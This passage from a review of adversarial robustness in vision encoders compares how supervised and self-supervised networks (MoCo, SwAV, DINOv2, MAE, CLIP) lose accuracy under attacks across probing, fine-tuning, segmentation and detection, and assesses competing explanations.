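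The evidence on class separation is no clearer. Çağatan and colleagues compared distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. They also measured how far a one-step attack moved the class scores, and divided that by how far it moved the representation. On ImageNet, this ratio was 3.0 for the supervised network and between 7.7 and 17.4 for the self-supervised ones, so the self-supervised networks' scores changed more for a given movement of the representation. This difference could come from the scale of the representations, because halving an encoder's outputs and doubling the probe's weights would double the ratio without changing any prediction. When they used changes in angle, which don't depend on scale, the supervised network had the highest ratio, at 1.4 compared with 0.7 to 1.2.

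### Linear probe or fine-tuning

Most of these tests freeze the encoder and train only a linear layer. Many users fine-tune the whole network on their labelled data, which can reverse the ranking. Çağatan and colleagues applied the one-step attack at a quarter of a grey level to CIFAR-10 classifiers built on ImageNet encoders. With a linear probe, the supervised encoder kept the most accuracy, 42.8%, and SwAV the least, 19.4%. After fine-tuning, SwAV kept the most, 79.9%, and the supervised encoder the least, 62.3%.

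This would make sense if self-supervised features were stable but poorly separated, since fine-tuning uses labels to separate the classes. On CIFAR-100, though, the supervised encoder ranked first with a linear probe but third of eight after fine-tuning, and SimCLR came last. A single-step attack is also a weak test, and the ranking again depends on the attack. Averaged over all 34 attacks, the supervised encoder was second from last on CIFAR-10 even with a linear probe.

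With a linear probe, encoders that are more vulnerable on ImageNet are usually more vulnerable on other datasets too. Fine-tuning also weakens this link for per-image attacks, where the rank correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.12. For universal attacks the correlation remained high, at 0.88, so fine-tuning seems to leave some of the original encoder's broad weaknesses in place.

### Segmentation and detection

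The advantage of self-supervised encoders shrinks or disappears in tasks that need more than one label per picture. Çağatan and colleagues added segmentation networks to the frozen encoders. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the supervised version lost 78% of its score under attack, and the self-supervised versions lost 73% to 76%. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the supervised version had the smallest loss, 74%, and BYOL had the largest, 84%.

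Results for object detection were just as uneven. In detecting people, the supervised encoder lost 79%, near the middle of a range from 75% to 85%. On COCO, which has many kinds of object, it lost 67% while the others lost 50% to 60%, so the others kept their advantage there. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the added segmentation and detection networks. If so, these results are weaker evidence about the encoders than the classification results are.

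### DINOv2, masked autoencoders and CLIP

Newer encoders are even harder to compare fairly because they differ in so many ways. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested two DINOv2 encoders and a masked autoencoder (MAE). Under per-image attacks, the small DINOv2 lost 56% of its accuracy, the base version 52% and MAE 50%, all within or close to the range of the older encoders. Çağatan and colleagues warn against firm conclusions. DINOv2 was trained on over 140 million images, and its smaller versions were trained to imitate a larger one. MAE does poorly with a linear probe, so its developers partly fine-tuned it.

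A one-step attack can also make MAE look more robust than it is. With a budget of one grey level, a single step left MAE with 41.6% accuracy, almost three times that of the base DINOv2 encoder. Multi-step PGD with the same budget left both below 3%.

Musso and colleagues found DINOv2 unusually resistant to adversarial attacks in detecting AI-generated images, and they attribute this to its self-supervised training. They think its objectives lead it to represent the structure of objects, whereas Swin often relies on textures that supervised training rewards. They compared only finished encoders, so the resistance could equally come from DINOv2's data, its size or the detection task. On ordinary classification, however, Pulfer and colleagues' label-free attack reduced a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 0.1%.

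Size has no consistent effect either. The base DINOv2 encoder was slightly more robust than the small one on ImageNet. But *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that the small encoder was the best of three sizes at spotting product defects, and that its lead grew under attack. That test included a defence adjusted to each encoder's width. The result still counts slightly against interference as the main cause, since the larger encoders have two to three times as many output dimensions.

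*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a common ImageNet test for supervised, self-supervised and caption-trained networks in which CLIP classifies images by comparing them with phrases, while DINO and MAE use a linear layer trained on ImageNet labels. Any difference in vulnerability between CLIP and the other two could therefore come from the classifier as well as the encoder.

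### Which explanations lose ground

The evidence most clearly weakens the idea that false negatives are the main cause of differences in robustness on ImageNet. MoCo v3 pushes images of the same class apart, but it was the most robust ResNet50 in Çağatan and colleagues' tests. DINO has no negative pairs, yet as a ResNet50 it lost the largest share of its accuracy under per-image attacks. False negatives explain the differences better on CIFAR-10, where they are a hundred times more common.

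Even on CIFAR-10, one result does not fit the pattern. In *Sharpness & Shift-Aware Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), an encoder trained with a contrastive loss that corrects for false negatives kept 51.4% accuracy under a one-step attack of 8 levels, compared with 64.2% for SimCLR. But Gupta and colleagues measured only 26.8% for SimCLR under an attack of the same kind and size, so the higher figures may come from an attack that worked poorly.

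The results are also evidence against supervised training causing most of the vulnerability. If networks were fragile mainly because labels reward any predictive pattern, removing the labels should have improved robustness much more consistently. Interference predicts the opposite, that encoders trained without labels are generally more vulnerable, but the results don't support that either. The linear explanation and the lack of constraint between training points are compatible with a mixed ranking, but neither explains in detail why MoCo v3 is so much more robust than MoCo v1.

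A better comparison, like the transfer experiment proposed in the previous section, would vary only the training objective and repeat each kind of training several times. Parmar's *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* uses the same linear-probing method for two DINOv2 encoders and MoCo v3, but includes no supervised encoder.

Researchers could take the images that every network classifies correctly and find the smallest change to each that alters a network's prediction, rather than choosing a budget. This would avoid the dispute over relative losses and the budgets at which every accuracy is zero. They should then record how far that change moves the representation and how far the image was from the class border. If Mehlman and Narayanan are right, it would take a larger change to the image to move a contrastive encoder's representation by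 a given fraction of the distance between ordinary images, but the representation would have less distance to move before the label changed.
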